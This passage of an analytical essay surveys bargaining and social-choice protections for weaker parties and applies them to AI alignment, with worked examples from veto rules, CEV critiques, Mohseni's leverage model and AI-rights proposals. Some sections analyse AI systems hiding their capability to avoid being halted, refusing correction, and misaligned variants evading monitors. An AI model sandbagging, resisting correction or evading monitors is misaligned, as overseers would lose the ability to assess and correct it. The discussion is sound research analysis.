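Suppose again that S can ruin both weak agents at no cost to itself, and that a law forbids them to waive their minimum of 25 by signing for less. The law helps them a little when the project is worth 100. If the project is worth only 75, the three would split the surplus of 45 equally without the law, which gives S 45 and each weak agent 15. With the law, S could keep at most 25 from a deal, less than the 30 it has alone, so it refuses and the weak agents get nothing. In this example, the law helps the weak agents if the project is worth at least 80 but less than 105. Below 80 it prevents a deal, and from 105 it makes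 no difference. If S also loses its power to ruin them, the law can no longer hurt them in this way, because they keep 25 when the talks fail.

The case for a ban is stronger when one holder's waiver harms another. Suppose W1 and W2 have pooled their data. Releasing it would be worth 30 to S but would harm W1 and W2 by 12 each. The table gives each agent's gain or loss under three rules.

| Rule on consent to the release | S | W1 | W2 |
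|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may sell consent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S needs consent from both | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| S needs consent from either one | +17 | +1 | −12 |

In the last row, S pays W1 13 for its consent and W2 gets nothing. S may be able to pay less. If each weak agent expects the other to sell, it will accept almost any price, because it will lose the 12 anyway. A ban on selling consent protects both, but they do better still if they can sell only together.

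A ban does the most harm to an agent whose right is the only valuable thing it has to sell.

### The proportional veto

A voting rule can protect a minority without anyone having to list its rights. Hervé Moulin's proportional veto, which Dong and colleagues adapt, lets a group of voters block a share of the options that roughly matches its share of the vote. In the version that Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out, a group T can strike out

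v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

options, where m is the number of options, n is the number of voters, |T| is the size of the group and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The group can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. The options that nobody can block form the *veto core*.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. Majority rule picks a. Under the proportional veto, the forty have ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, which they use against a. The sixty also have one, which they use against c, so b wins. Which result is better depends on the decision. If the options are meeting times, most people can probably attend at b, whereas a would leave the hall half empty. If they are candidates for president,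 b would face constant opposition from 60 percent of the public.

Moulin proved that the veto core always contains at least one option. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains that the core excludes any option that more than n/m voters rank last, where n is the number of voters and m is the number of options. With 100 voters and three options, at least 34 people who share a worst option are needed to block it this way. With 20 options, six are enough.

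This means that adding a useless option to the list can cancel the minority's protection. Suppose the sixty add a second version of option a that everyone finds slightly worse than the first. With four options, the forty still have one veto, but the sixty now have two. The forty cannot veto both versions of a, while the sixty can veto b and c, so the original a wins.

The same rule gives exact guarantees when S, W1 and W2 divide 100, if we choose how to count the possible divisions. Suppose they all count equally. Each agent is a third of the voters, so it can block a division if it prefers more than two thirds of all divisions to that one. The fraction of divisions that give an agent more than a share x is (1 − x)², which exceeds two thirds when x is below 18.4 percent, so each agent is sure of at least 18.4. The weak agents can jointly block a division if more than a third of all divisions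 are better for both of them. That fraction is the square of S's share, so S can get at most 57.7. But 18.4 is less than the 25 each weak agent has alone, because the rule does not depend on what the agents could get without a deal.

The veto core can also contain many options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with random rankings, many voters and few options, it contains half the options on average. To choose among them, they propose a procedure in which all voters "eat" their least-liked option at the same speed, moving on to the next when it is gone, and the last option left wins. In the example with three options, the sixty finish c when the forty have eaten two thirds of a. The sixty then start on b, but half of it is left when the forty finish a, so b wins.

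A group that can block bad options may still have no say in choosing good ones. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* extends the proportional veto principle to committee elections, where a group may want a seat as well as a veto. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) finds that when the vote produces a ranking of all the options, veto protection can conflict with proportional representation for groups that vote alike.

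### Worst-case guarantees

*Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) judges a procedure by how well an agent can do if everyone else acts against that agent. When two people share a cake and one cuts while the other chooses, each can be sure of getting half by their own reckoning. If both instead demand a share and get nothing when the demands are incompatible, neither can be sure of getting anything.

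With n agents and p outcomes, each agent can have (p − 1)/n vetoes, rounded down, and at least one outcome will remain. Three agents choosing among ten outcomes can strike out three each, so each can guarantee itself at least its fourth-worst outcome.

Lotteries allow other guarantees. With three agents and six outcomes, each agent might strike out one outcome before a random draw from the rest. At worst, an agent's two favourites are struck out by the other two agents. In another procedure, each agent names its favourite. If the favourites all differ, the draw is between them, and if only two agents agree, it is between the two outcomes named and a third. Each agent then has at least a one-in-three chance of its favourite and at most a one-in-three chance of its worst. The simplest procedure lets any agent insist on a draw from all six outcomes.

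The table gives the expected payoffs these procedures guarantee to two agents. From worst to best, the six outcomes are worth 0, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 to the first agent, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 60 to the second.

| Procedure | Chances in the worst case, from worst outcome to best | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto each, then a draw | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Draw based on favourites | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3 | 23.3 | 20 |
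| Draw from all six | 1/6 each | 29.2 | 10 |

A veto suits an agent that mainly needs to avoid ruin, but is no use to one that hopes for a single good outcome. Bogomolnaia and colleagues likewise recommend vetoes for choosing expensive infrastructure or filling a post for life. They recommend the draw based on favourites for dividing time between activities.

These guarantees are especially useful to an agent that lacks skill or information, because it can secure them without knowing what the others want or will do. But S gets the same guarantees as W1, and they cover only what happens inside the procedure.

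### Aligning AI with many people

Developers who want an AI system to act as people wish have to decide what it should do when people disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats this as a social choice problem, as do several earlier works, including one by Conitzer and others (2024). The options are the possible responses to a request, and the model is in effect a lottery over them. Whether a small group is guaranteed anything depends on the rule chosen. The paper's maximal lottery rule would not protect the forty people in the earlier example, because it gives all the probability to an option that beats every other by majority vote, as option a does.

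*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents two methods for writing a statement meant to represent a group fairly. The first chooses a lottery over statements by maximizing the product of the participants' payoffs. If a group were split sixty to forty and each side valued only its own favourite statement, the forty would have a 40 percent chance of getting theirs. The second searches for a single statement that suits the worst-off participant as well as possible. In tests, it found statements that suited the worst-off participant better, but a participant with very unusual views may still be poorly represented.

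*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies the proportional veto to the practically unlimited number of statements that an AI system can write. Its algorithm samples statements and voters, and with high probability picks a statement in or near the veto core. Small groups get little protection. Ten percent of the people can block a statement only if they all prefer more than 90 percent of what the system might have written to it. If the system rarely writes anything they like, they may have to accept a statement they dislike.

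In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) apply similar ideas to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

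In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 percent to one that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to a ban on pork. The theory with the most credence favours the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. They think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and some strongly object to each of the other dishes.

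A small theory has bargaining power in this parliament but no guarantee. Suppose one theory has 90 delegates and another has 10. Each theory values its favourite option at 100 and the other's at 0, so the imagined lottery is worth 90 to the large theory and 10 to the small one. If a compromise is worth 95 to the large theory and 60 to the small one, both groups of delegates will vote for it. If the best compromise is worth 85 and 90, the large theory's delegates will reject it and win the real vote, leaving the small theory with 0 instead of the 10 it expected from the lottery. The delegates could instead bargain under the Nash solution, with the lottery as the disagreement point. The small theory would then be guaranteed at least 10, but only if the lottery really took place when bargaining failed.

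Nick Bostrom, who first suggested the parliament, also wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes him as saying he had no full specification of this.

### Power from a willingness to harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want on reflection, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). In one version, each person has a delegate who bargains in a parliament like Newberry and Ord's. Thomas Cederborg objects in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this version gives extra power to people who want to hurt others.

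He imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Suppose there is one fanatic among 100 people. The others value being left alone at 100, a lesser punishment at −5,000 and the worst punishment at −1,000,000. If the fanatic votes for the worst, the imagined lottery is worth

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901

to each of the others, so they would rather agree to the lesser punishment. If the fanatic values the worst punishment at 100, the lesser one at 10 and no punishment at 0, he agrees too, because a certain 10 is better than a 1 percent chance of 100. Ninety-nine people then vote for their own punishment. The worse the punishments an AI could devise, the more they would accept to avoid the worst one.

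The lottery has put the victims' disagreement point far below what they would have if the fanatic left them alone. A ban on blackmail would not help, because the fanatic wants the punishment itself and isn't bluffing or inventing a threat to get something else. Diffractor's remedy, which counts only fallback plans that each side would want to carry out, fails for the same reason. Yudkowsky's page on the proposal now has a note accepting the objection.

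Cederborg's remedy gives each person special influence over which preferences about them count. If Steve is one of the people the AI serves, the AI ignores any preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatic's wish to punish the others then has no weight, so they have no reason to give in. The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from measures of social welfare. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

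In Sen's example, Cederborg's rule would have the AI ignore Prude's wish about what Lewd reads and Lewd's wish about what Prude reads. Lewd would then read the book, although both would rather Prude read it. But each could approve of the AI counting the other's wish, which would work like Gibbard's waiver.

The remedy works better against spite than against greed. If S wants W1's computers because it needs computers, its preference may not be about W1, in which case the AI would count it. The exception for well-being is also open to abuse, since a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment saves souls. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the rule to exclude such cases, but someone still has to decide what counts as a preference about Steve and what counts as concern for him.

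### When everyone has a veto

A stronger rule, which lets each person block any outcome that harms them, can leave no outcome to choose. Suppose three agents have to choose among three sites for a data centre, and each site harms a different agent. If each agent has a veto, no site is left. In general, when there are no more outcomes than agents, every outcome may be somebody's worst, so no procedure without lotteries can guarantee that everyone avoids their worst outcome. An AI would therefore need more than eight billion options to give eight billion people one veto each.

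Even smaller vetoes can rule out every option if groups can combine them too easily. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) tests a stronger proportional veto, in which a group can block an option even if its members prefer different alternatives to it. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can block their own worst option, and together they can block b, because each prefers something to it. This rules out all three options, including b, the obvious compromise.

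Universal consent may also be slow or impossible to reach. *Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders who negotiate fairness settings for an AI system over 150 rounds. They never agreed under a unanimity rule, but they agreed in every round under a rule that first narrowed the range around the median position and then applied Nash bargaining. Their total satisfaction under this combined rule was 1.6 times as high as under Nash bargaining alone. One stakeholder can still do badly when the total is high, and those far from the median are most at risk from the narrowing.

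Under Cederborg's rule, the AI ignores every wish to harm Steve but doesn't rule out any outcomes, so it always has a permitted option. This makes the guarantee weaker, since the AI may still choose, for other reasons, an outcome that is bad for Steve.

Dennis Mueller's voting by veto, from 1978, gives each voter only one veto. Each voter proposes an option, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out one option each. With S, W1 and W2 there are four options and three vetoes, so one option survives and no agent has to accept its worst. If S proposes to keep 90 while the others make moderate proposals, both weak agents will rank S's proposal last and one of them will strike it out. But the order of the vetoes can affect the result, and W1 may still have to accept its second-worst option.

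Another possibility is to prevent anyone from blocking the no-interaction baseline and to require everyone's consent for anything else. An AI that acts on behalf of all humanity may have no such baseline, because even doing nothing leaves some people exposed to harm that the AI could have prevented.

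## Proposals from cooperative AI and the problem of enforcement

A floor of 25 helps W1 only if S respects it. S may respect it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, because it has no way to break it, or because it cares what happens to W1. Much of the theory so far assumes one of these. Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems can bargain without damaging conflict, have more reason to ask which one holds, because an AI system far more capable than its partners might be able to ignore a rule that binds everyone else.

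### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

In the earlier example with S and a single weak agent W, S makes 30 a year alone, W makes 25, and they make 65 if they cooperate. This year S cannot harm W, so S gets 35 and W gets 30. S now wants to buy equipment that will raise next year's total to 85 but will also let S ruin W without losing anything itself. Next year's disagreement point will then be 30 for S and 0 for W, and they will agree on 57.5 for S and 27.5 for W. W is better off blocking the purchase, if it can, and continuing to get 30.

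Both could gain from the equipment. If W got 31 next year, S would keep 54, far more than the 35 it gets now. S can promise W the 31, but once S owns the equipment, it gains 3.5 by reopening the bargain, and W cannot stop it. So W blocks the purchase, and they lose 20 a year that they could have shared. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In 1995, James Fearon made it one of his explanations for war, arguing that a declining state may fight now because the rising one cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

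A contract would solve the problem if a court could make S pay, but the court would have to stay stronger than S.

### Mohseni's model of human leverage

Mohseni puts humans in W's position and AI systems in S's, and asks when trade alone would leave humans above their no-interaction baseline, which here is what they had before AI. The model has eight parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI) |
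| κ | Capability: the AI's output per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human support |
| x̄ | The share of resources humans need in order to provide that support |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | The AI's loss if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| p | The AI's bargaining weight |
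| α | Alignment: the weight of the human payoff in the AI's own payoff |

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. A share of x gives humans a payoff of

1 − e^(−sx)

Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands (s = 3), humans need only a third of them to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls the share they need x_h, which equals 1/s with this formula.

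An AI with no care for humans (α = 0) produces κθ if it takes everything, and κ(1 − x) if it leaves humans enough to keep supporting it. It will therefore give up at most a share of 1 − θ, and a deal that leaves both sides above their baselines exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If x_h is 1/3 and x̄ is 0.05, an AI that could do half as well without humans as with them would leave them up to half the resources, so any share between a third and a half suits both sides. With the same values, an AI that could do 80 percent as well alone would leave humans at most a fifth, which is too little. Capability does not appear in the condition because it multiplies what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with human help by the same factor. In this model, humans are therefore better placed with a very capable AI that needs them than with a mediocre one that doesn't.

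Even when a good deal exists, humans may not get it. Suppose the AI depends completely on humans, but humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would push them down to the remaining half, a payoff of 0.32, because they would accept it. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A good deal existed in 62.3 percent of them, but an AI without alignment agreed to one in only 36.8 percent. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

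Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI. The most the AI will then concede is 1 − θ + γ. If it no longer needs humans at all, they stay above their baseline only if γ is greater than x_h. Suppose humans could destroy 400 units of output in a conflict with an AI that has a capability of 1,000. Then γ is 40 percent, which is enough to secure the third they need. If the AI's capability doubles and the damage stays the same, γ falls to 20 percent and humans can no longer secure that share. Even when the threat works, the arrangement isn't mutually beneficial, since the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

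Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until the supplier gets no more than its disagreement payoff, much as the weak agents did when S needed only some of their votes. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else already needs a high degree of alignment when θ is 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

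### Alignment, commitments and sanctions

Once θ reaches 1 and humans can do the AI no damage, only the AI's care for them can keep them above the baseline. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the alignment it needs is

α* = κ / (κ + u′)

where u′ is what a little more of the resources would add to the human payoff at the share x_h. With s = 3, u′ is about 1.1, so α* is 0.90 for a capability of 10 and 0.999 for a capability of 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units of the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 does not, but it requires the AI's goals to be insatiable, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the AI compared with what it is worth to humans.

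In a two-period version of the model, humans can stop the AI from becoming independent while they still have leverage, just as W can block S's purchase. They do so whenever they expect worse terms later, which often wastes a gain that both sides could have shared. In Mohseni's numerical example, wasteful halts occur in 65 percent of cases when the AI has no alignment and in 86 percent when α is 0.8. The rate is higher in the second case because a moderately aligned AI treats humans so well in the first period that they have more to lose by letting the transition continue. Wasteful halts disappear only when α is above about 0.995.

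A binding promise would also prevent the waste, but someone would have to enforce it on an AI that may later outthink them. The promise's terms would reflect the balance of power when it was signed, so Mohseni recommends building such commitment devices early.

If an AI loses little enough by hiding its ability, a rule that halts any AI above some level of capability gives every highly capable AI a reason to hide, including an aligned one that values continuing to operate. Humans then learn nothing from the capability test, and an AI caught hiding its ability is no more likely to be misaligned than any other. The same problem arises when S does badly on a negotiation test on purpose, except that here good intentions don't remove the motive. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as what they can do.

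Alignment may not last either. AI systems exist in many variants, and a variant that gives humans nothing has more resources with which to spread. Suppose aligned variants leave humans a share x_a, monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q, and a detected variant loses a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

σq < x_a

If x_a is a third and a detected variant loses half its resources, monitors have to catch more than two thirds of the misaligned variants. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread among them. If they detect 90 percent of misaligned variants at the start, the aligned variants win only while misaligned ones make up less than 26 percent of the population.

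Mohseni concludes that alignment has to replace human leverage, and that reliable sanctions have to maintain the alignment. But whoever imposes the sanctions must be able to take half of a powerful system's resources, which is itself considerable leverage. Humans might keep this power over each variant separately after losing it over all of them together, just as a police force can arrest any one citizen but not the whole population. The model doesn't establish that humans would keep it.

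### Objections to the model

Nature has many lasting partnerships between very unequal organisms, such as cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that these partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the same work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

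Economic growth could make humans so cheap to support that an AI would do so even if it cared about them only slightly. Mohseni partly agrees, because if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the alignment required stays well below 1 (about 0.73 if s and κ are equal). But an AI that doesn't care about humans at all still has no reason to give them even a tiny share. People may also want to be able to correct the AI. An AI that cares little about them has a reason to refuse correction, and the more often they would correct it, the more it has to care about them before it accepts correction.

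An independent AI might leave humans alone. In that case δ is 0 and humans keep their baseline, as Mohseni agrees. They could still end up worse off without a war if the AI outbid them for land, energy and materials.

The last objection is that institutions could protect humans regardless of the AI's goals. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the law. If other AI systems enforce it, their care for humans matters, and if the rule is built into the AI, it is a form of alignment. This uses "alignment" loosely, because a system that cannot break a rule need not care about anyone. Such a system would still address the worry behind the objection, though it is unclear whether it would be easier to build than one that cares.

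The argument's main weakness is that Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems will become independent and that humans will lose the power to impose proportionate costs on them. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists think they may, θ might never reach 1.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start from the present, when AI systems are the weaker party because companies own them and can switch them off or reprogram them. A capable system whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to mutual conflict.

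Threatening an AI with punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects to be switched off has nothing to lose. Promising never to switch it off would not help much either, because humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring that right as AI systems become more capable, and the right helps one side only at the other's expense. A contract in which each side agrees not to destroy the other also fails, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue for the breach.

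Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems smaller legal powers, like those corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and a long series of such deals gives both sides something to lose. Suppose an AI could gain 60 by seizing everything today, while trade brings it 8 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, indefinite trade is worth 8/(1 − 0.9), or 80, so the AI gains more by keeping the peace. If the AI owned property, courts could also punish it for violence or fraud by taking that property away.

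If trade brings the AI only 5 a year, trade is worth 50 in total and the AI seizes everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that the point at which trade becomes worth so little may be further off than many people expect. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything might pay them to do its less valuable work so that it can spend its own time on more valuable work. Mohseni answers that humans have to contribute enough to cover the share they need. If an AI could do 95 percent as well without them, it would give them at most 5 percent of the resources, and they would need to be twenty times as productive as before AI to live as well on that share as they used to.

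The two works nearly agree about the most capable systems. In a passage Mohseni quotes, Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that "may simply not need anything from humans" and would run no risk in attacking them. Much of the disagreement about less capable systems comes from how the two works define success. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent catastrophic violence. The agreement that gave each weak agent 23.3 under threat of ruin meets that standard because S never carried out the threat, but it fails Mohseni's because both agents had 25 before they met S.

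### Safe Pareto improvements

Two AI systems that can make irrevocable commitments may commit to incompatible demands. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For instance, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

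*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties who bargain through computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. This may happen because each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, believing the other will probably give way.

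The remedy is a program that can renegotiate:

1. Each program has a default way of bargaining, and the programs work out what would happen if both used their defaults.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both parties.
3. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the defaults stand.

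The assistants in the example can fall back on slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to accept enough fallback outcomes to guarantee both of them a minimum. Each party's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the example, this is 1 for each person. The second person would also get 1 by giving way completely, so the fallback does not reward stubbornness. A fallback worth 2 to the second person would reward it, so the first person may refuse to offer it.

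This guarantee is much lower than the floors discussed earlier. When S and W divide 65, one efficient outcome gives S everything, so W's guaranteed minimum is 0. If S can ruin W without losing anything itself, the guarantee doesn't help W, because W already gets 0 when the talks fail. If a fight would instead leave W with a debt of 20, the guarantee would help by sparing W that debt.

A ban on agreements below 25 would make the guarantee more useful. W's worst efficient outcome would then be 25, so under the theory's assumptions W would get at least that even if the talks broke down. A ban on low agreements cannot ensure this alone. S would have to go along with the fallback, but in this example it would lose nothing by doing so.

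The assumptions are strong. Everyone knows everyone's payoffs, the parties submit their programs at the same time, and each program can read the others exactly. Parties also accept additional fallback outcomes whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, and they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, lists several of these as open problems. Its unpublished work suggests that the parties may not need to commit simultaneously, but it has not yet checked this carefully. It also acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives a counterpart little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

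Safe Pareto improvements of this kind are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which A demands half of the influence over a future AI's values, while B demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, each tries to seize control without using the device. The Center considers it a strength that the demands stay the same, because higher demands would make conflict more likely and lower ones would invite exploitation. The procedure therefore limits the damage a weak agent suffers from conflict but does not improve the terms it can get by agreement.

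It could even worsen them if a strong agent demanded more because fighting had become less harmful. The Center therefore studies conditions such as *participation independence*, under which an agent's demands are the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, this condition holds because the parties choose their programs independently.

### Boundaries, consent and comparable minds

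Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed a more protective default in a series of posts on boundaries that he began in 2022. A boundary separates a living system from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell or a border for a country. Critch's natural default when two parties can't agree is that each respects the other's boundaries. This could supply the disagreement point that bargaining theory needs but doesn't specify how to choose. In the three-agent example, S would not be allowed to ruin the others, and each weak agent would get 31.7.

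It is hard to define what counts as crossing a boundary. Breaking into W1's computers clearly does, but refusing to sell W1 electricity probably doesn't, although either could ruin it. Outbidding people for land, Mohseni's example of how humans could lose out without a war, probably doesn't either. Tenants would have to leave, while owners could refuse to sell, so a default based on boundaries protects agents who already own what they need. It also needs an enforcer, unless the strong agent accepts the default because it cares about others or fears retaliation.

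Consent makes it permissible to cross a boundary, as when a patient agrees to surgery, but W1 also consented to 23.3. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by whether the proposal makes the person worse or better off than in the normal and expected course of events. By that test, S threatens W1 if W1 could otherwise expect to keep its 25. If S has been able to ruin W1 for so long that W1 expects to have nothing, the same 23.3 looks like a generous offer. A rule that respects consent therefore has to set the baseline for this comparison first, and the strong party should not choose it.

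Consent also means less when one mind is far more capable than the other. W1 might freely agree to each of a hundred clauses without seeing that together they give S control of W1's data. Theories of government arguably presuppose comparable minds, and several classics say something close to this. Thomas Hobbes based his case for the state on the observation that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with allies. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if we lived among rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, we would owe them kindness but not justice. In 1961, H. L. A. Hart listed approximate equality among the facts about people that make a system of mutual restraint necessary and possible.

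If this is right, vetoes and voting thresholds are likely to fail before guaranteed minimums do, because vetoes and thresholds rely on weak agents to recognize a bad proposal. The law has rules for very unequal minds, such as those that bind guardians and trustees, but these are enforced by a court with power over the guardian or trustee. Hume's argument is about what people have reason to do when they have nothing to fear, and it leaves room for protection based on kindness. Mohseni reaches much the same conclusion about alignment.

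### Agents that negotiate for people

Enforcement is easier when AI agents bargain for human principals, because a state can still punish the people and companies behind the agents. But people must first be able to use an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms block agents, often secretly, under rules written for simpler bots. A platform that shuts out other agents can push its customers towards its own agent, which may serve the platform's interests.

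Pattison and colleagues defend three principles. People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overload, not to protect their competitive position, and should use the least restrictive means available. Overload is a real concern, since some platforms told the researchers that an agent answering a single question may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user.

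The proposal focuses on the United States, where enforcement would depend on the Federal Trade Commission or new legislation. Under the proposal, the Commission might be able to treat secret blocking as a deceptive practice, but it cannot simply declare a general right to use agents.

A right to use an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent is good. One remedy would be a baseline agent service, which gives everyone an agent of some minimum quality, as some countries provide a lawyer to defendants who can't afford one. In the three-agent example, when S had three times the bargaining weight of each weak agent, the weak agents got 29 each without threats and 14 each when S could ruin them. Equally skilled negotiators would raise those payoffs to 31.7 and 23.3, but 23.3 is still less than the weak agents had alone. The service's agents would also have to improve as the agents S can buy improve,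 because bargaining weight depends on relative skill.

A marketplace could instead match agents of similar capability. Suppose W and S can jointly gain 10, but S's better agent takes three quarters, so W gains 2.5. If W is matched with an equally skilled partner, it gets half of the joint gain, so it does better only if that gain is more than 5. Often the strong party is strong because it has something nobody else can offer, and then W may lose by being matched with someone else. It would be better to let W deal with S and require both to use the same model for the negotiation. The marketplace would still have to check that S didn't give its copy better information or more computing time.

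Developers can also set negotiation norms for their own agents without waiting for a law. For example, they can train their models to avoid threats or to tell their principals when they are outmatched. These norms do not bind other developers' models, so if W's agent has to bargain gently and S's does not, W may get a smaller share. When both sides use the same company's models, the company can restrain both, but it may be reluctant to if it charges more for a stronger negotiator.

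The table shows which of the four devices each proposal includes. None includes an asymmetric threshold, probably because most of the proposals concern contracts between two parties, where neither can be outvoted.

| Proposal | Power measure | Veto | Asymmetric threshold | Guaranteed minimum | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni's recommendations | Yes, of the AI's dependence on humans | Humans can halt the transition while they have leverage | No | Only if the AI commits early to future terms | Humans at first, then monitors from outside the AI population |
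| Salib and Goldstein's rights for AI | No | Either side can refuse a contract | No | Property, and compensation for damage | Courts, while trade and penalties outweigh the gain from violence |
| Safe Pareto improvements | No | Either side can refuse a fallback | No | The party's worst efficient outcome | The programs, if others can read them and nobody can alter them |
| Critch's boundaries | No | Over what lies within one's own boundary | No | The baseline, if boundaries cover every threat | None specified |
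| Pattison and colleagues' principles | No | No | No | Access through one's own agent | The Federal Trade Commission or a legislature |
| Baseline agent services | No | No | No | An agent of minimum quality | Whoever funds the service |
| Matching by capability | Yes, of the agents' skill | No | No | No | The marketplace |
| A developer's negotiation norms | Possibly | No | No | Depends on the norms | The developer, for its own models |

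## Experiments with people

People turn down insulting offers at a cost to themselves, and they sometimes give money to strangers who cannot demand it. Most bargaining theory instead describes agents who want as much as possible for themselves. Such an agent accepts any offer better than its disagreement payoff, so a veto guarantees it no more than that payoff.

### Partial vetoes

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the responder has no say. Purely selfish players would behave almost identically in the two games, because a responder who only wants money will accept a penny. But as Suleiman (1996) notes in *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, the most common offer in several ultimatum experiments was an even split. Fear of rejection explains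 only part of this. MobLab, a company that runs games for classrooms, found first offers only about 10 percent higher in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, though this rough figure comes from teaching, not a controlled study.

Suleiman built a game that lies between the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If the responder rejects, both players keep a fraction δ of what the proposal would have given them, so the game is an ultimatum game when δ is 0 and a dictator game when δ is 1. Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100 and δ is 0.9. A rejection leaves the proposer with 72 and the responder with 18, so the veto costs the proposer 8 and the responder 2. A selfish responder would accept the offer at any value of δ, but Suleiman found that both players' behaviour and beliefs changed systematically with δ.

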